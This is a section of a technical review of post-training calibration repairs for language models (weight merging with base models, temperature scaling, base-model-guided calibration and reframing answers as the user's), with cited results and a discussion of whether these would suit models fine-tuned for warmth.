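Calibration can be partly repaired after training. Averaging a tuned model's weights with those of its base model can restore much of the lost calibration, but it also undoes some of what the model learned in tuning. Other repairs correct only the confidence score, which takes less compute but leaves wrong answers unchanged. Nobody seems to have tried any of these repairs on a model trained to sound warm.

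### Averaging two sets of weights

Model merging combines the weights of two or more models. The simplest version takes a weighted average of a base model and its tuned version:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

The interpolated model is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$. If a weight is 0.20 in the base model and 0.30 in the tuned model, it becomes 0.27 at $\lambda = 0.7$. Interpolation needs no training data, but it does need both sets of weights, so outsiders can't do it with a closed model.

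Averaging the weights of two networks that started from different random weights usually produces a network that works badly, because each has learned to use its neurons in its own way. But models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay in the same low-error region, or basin, so averaging their weights usually works. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) combined 72 fine-tuned versions of an image model this way. Adding models to the average only when they improved it gave 81.0% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 80.4% for the best single model. On harder sets of images, such as sketches, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.8%. Averaging all 72 did slightly worse than the best single model on ImageNet, possibly because a high learning rate can push a model into a different basin.

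*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used weight averaging to reduce forgetting in a language model with 3 billion weights. As RLHF raised the model's reward, its translation and reading comprehension got worse. Averaging the weights from before and after RLHF gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, weight penalties and LoRA. It even beat replay on two of three benchmarks when the replayed text was four times the size of the RLHF data. But averaging also lowered the reward, and the paper didn't study calibration.

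### How much calibration merging restores

Hu and colleagues merged seven instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and on GPQA. The last column shows the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as "write at least 400 words".

| Llama 3.1 8B | BBH: accuracy | BBH: ECE | GPQA: accuracy | GPQA: ECE | IFEval |
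|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 46.5% | 0.025 | 31.5% | 0.058 | 7.8% |
| Merged, λ = 0.7 | 50.5% | 0.058 | 33.0% | 0.065 | 28.8% |
| Merged, λ = 0.9 | 51.0% | 0.074 | 32.4% | 0.080 | 39.2% |
| Tuned | 50.7% | 0.198 | 29.1% | 0.320 | 73.0% |

Merging removed most of the calibration error, and the only loss of accuracy was 0.2 points on BBH at $\lambda = 0.7$. The gains in accuracy are less certain. The BBH gain is only 0.3 points, and GPQA has only about 550 different questions, so a 4-point gain there could be due to chance.

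These figures come from SLERP, a variant that moves between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. Where Hu and colleagues also tried the straight line, accuracy and ECE were nearly the same.

The last step, from $\lambda = 0.9$ to the tuned model, makes a surprisingly large difference. Llama's IFEval score rises by 34 points in this step, compared with 31 points in all the earlier steps combined. In all seven models, ECE on MMLU-Pro also rises more in the last step than in any earlier one. One possible reason is that the tuned models were run with their chat template and the merged models without it, but Hu and colleagues don't say whether they used a template. If only the tuned models had one, some of the improvement in calibration from merging came from dropping the template. Dropping it also lowered the same Llama model's ECE in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' MMLU experiment.

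Hu and colleagues report that merging helps larger models more. On MMLU-Pro, the best merge was less than 1 point more accurate than the tuned model for Gemma 3 4B, but more than 4 points more accurate for the 12B and 27B versions. Roughly half of that gain only recovered accuracy the models had lost during tuning. The Qwen models don't fit the trend, since the gain was 5 points at 3B and less than 3 at 7B.

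### What merging gives up

A Llama model that follows 39% of instructions instead of 73% is a poor assistant, even if it is well calibrated. The trade-off was different in Gemma 3 12B. At $\lambda = 0.9$, it kept nearly all of its instruction following (76% compared with 77%), but its ECE on MMLU-Pro only fell from 0.53 to 0.43. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its ECE was lower, at 0.27, but its IFEval score was only 48%.

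Merging also weakens safety training. On ToxiGen, a test of toxic language, Gemma's safety score fell from 86.4 to 58.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$, compared with 43.2 for the base model. Hu and colleagues argue that merging creates no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no merged model is less safe than it. But in their own results, every merged version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored between 57.8 and 59.3, slightly below the base model's 60.3. The base model's availability is also irrelevant to a developer whose users would otherwise be talking to the tuned model.

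### Temperature scaling

A much simpler repair, temperature scaling, divides a model's scores by a constant $T$ before turning them into probabilities. For a single answer with confidence $p$, the new confidence $p'$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A model might give every answer 95% confidence but get only 70% right. The log-odds of 95% are $\ln 19 \approx 2.94$. Dividing by $T = 3.5$ gives 0.84, which corresponds to 70% confidence. The model's ECE falls from 0.25 to 0, and its Brier score from 0.27 to 0.21. To choose $T$, a developer tests the model on a few hundred questions with known answers and picks the value that makes its confidence best fit the results.

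Temperature scaling leaves the three wrong answers wrong, because dividing every score by the same positive number can't change which answer ranks first. If a model gives Sydney 60% and Canberra 40%, then at $T = 3.5$ it gives Sydney 53%. Anyone who sees the lower number has more reason to doubt the answer, but the model still answers Sydney. For the same reason, scaling can't undo a model's agreement with a user's false claim.

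Correcting a model's confidence scores after training does not change its wording. A chatbot that writes "It's definitely Sydney" will keep writing it unless the developer uses the corrected score to change the reply or show a warning.

### Merging and scaling on mathematics problems

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) compared merging with other methods on models that learned mathematics from their own solutions. In the standard method, STaR, a model attempts many problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. Their own method, EpiCaR, also trains the model to judge whether each attempt is correct, using the wrong attempts as well. They measured confidence by asking the model "Is the answer correct?" and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table gives the resulting ECE.

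| Model | Base | STaR | STaR, merged with base | STaR, temperature scaling | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.492 | 0.381 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.240 | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.190 | 0.117 | 0.131 |

Merging's apparently weak results are a fair test only for Qwen3 4B. STaR had not made the other two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, any worse calibrated than their base models, so merging had nothing to restore. For Qwen3 4B, the result depends on $\lambda$, which is 0.8 in the table. At $\lambda = 0.2$, ECE was 0.102, almost as low as the base model's, and accuracy was 41.8% instead of 43.2%.

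Temperature scaling did better than these merges in every row, although it needed 500 labelled problems. Llama's remaining error of 0.381 shows one limit of temperature scaling. With only two options, "yes" and "no", scaling can lower confidence towards 50% but never below it. The model got 13.5% of the problems right, so if it leans towards "yes" on all of them, its ECE can't fall below about 0.365.

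EpiCaR improved how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which scaling can't do. In Qwen3 4B, separation was 0.84 after EpiCaR and 0.77 after STaR, where 0.5 is chance. But EpiCaR made calibration worse in the smallest models, raising ECE in Qwen3 1.7B from 0.10 to 0.30.

### Using the base model as a guide

Several newer methods use the base model's calibration without mixing in its weights, so the tuned model keeps its tone and safety training. *SupportCal* (2026) fits a single temperature for the tuned model against its base model, so it needs no labelled answers. *BaseCal* (2026) either has the base model re-evaluate the tuned model's answers or trains a small add-on that recovers a calibrated confidence from the tuned model's internal states.

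These methods, like merging, assume that the base model is better calibrated than the tuned one, which isn't always true. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight pairs of models at sorting users' requests by purpose, and in three of them the tuned model was better calibrated. Tuning roughly halved ECE on this task in Qwen 2.5 3B and 7B, although it made both far worse calibrated on MMLU-Pro. Nakkiran and colleagues found another exception in mathematics, where base models are well calibrated if they answer at once but not if they reason first.

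### Presenting the answer as the user's

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues based a repair on ownership bias, a model's extra confidence in its own answers. The repair needs no access to the weights. After the model answers, the developer starts a new conversation, puts both the question and the answer in the user's message, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.

The table shows average ECE on MMLU for the six open models. The last column subtracts the reported improvement from the column before it.

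| How confidence was collected | Base | Tuned, answer as its own | Tuned, answer as the user's |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| Choice of seven phrases | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

When models express confidence in words, this recovers most or all of the calibration lost in tuning. An ECE of 0.43 is still very poor, though, partly because the researchers asked about all four options and not just the model's own choice. The benefit also varied a lot. With stated percentages, ECE fell by 0.35 in Qwen3 30B but by only 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B. Average improvements on TruthfulQA were smaller, at 0.06 to 0.08. The method also lowered GPT-5.2's ECE by 0.08 to 0.11.

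Presenting the model's answer as the user's might repair calibration less well in a warm model. The method depends on the model being more sceptical of the user's answers than of its own, and warmth fine-tuning may make a model more inclined to agree with users. If that tendency were strong enough, the method could raise confidence instead of lowering it. The experiments covered only ordinary tuned models and questions with objective answers.

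### What merging would do to tone

No published test of merging seems to measure warmth, accuracy and calibration together. A natural place to start would be the models that Ibrahim and colleagues made warm, which could be merged with either of two earlier versions. Merging with the pretrained base model could reduce the overconfidence that came from instruction tuning, but with the loss of safety and instruction following that Hu and colleagues found. Merging with the instruction-tuned model from just before the warmth training should avoid most of that loss. But that model is probably already overconfident, and its calibration is roughly the best that such a merge could recover.

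Either merge may dilute the warmth. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on dialogues showing a high or low level of each of five personality traits. They then scaled the weight changes by different values of $\lambda$ and added them back to the original model, which is equivalent to the merging formula. The strength of the trait had a correlation above 0.9 with $\lambda$, and the merged model's personality lay between the original's and the tuned model's when $\lambda$ was below 1.

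Merging is worthwhile only if it reduces errors faster than it reduces warmth. If both fell at the same rate, a half-and-half merge of the warm Qwen 32B would recover about half of the 9.7 points it lost on plain questions but lose about half of its added warmth, and merging would offer little that lighter training doesn't. Lin and colleagues found that averaging beat early stopping, which gives some hope that errors would fall faster, but they measured a general reward and not warmth.

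Merging some layers with the original model more than others might help. Lin and colleagues found that averaging only the early layers improved both reward and test scores. Sun and colleagues found that the internal states of their personality models differed more from the original's in the later layers, especially after layer 16 of 32. A developer could restore the early layers to their original weights and keep the fine-tuned weights in the later layers to preserve the warm style. This would fail if the later layers also cause the errors.

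Another result suggests that weight changes from personality training contain more than the trait. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the change for high agreeableness, the model's agreeableness fell from 4.24 to 2.60 out of 5, as expected. Subtracting the change for *low* agreeableness should have raised the score, and they report that it did, but their table shows a fall to 3.60. The same happened with the other four traits. They think all the changes share general conversational habits, so subtracting any of them damages the model's ability to hold a conversation.

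Warmth fine-tuning probably mixes things in the same way, changing the tone but also whatever else the conversations teach. Ordinary merging shrinks both. A developer who had also trained a neutral control on the same conversations could try to keep only the tone:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,(\theta_{\text{warm}} - \theta_{\text{neutral}})$$

Any change that the two tuned models share cancels out. If most of the damage comes from the conversations themselves, as Shi and colleagues argue, the result should be a warm model with few extra errors. If the warm wording causes most of it, the errors should remain. Shi and colleagues released their code and data, including the neutral and warm versions of the same conversations, so other researchers could try this without building a new dataset.
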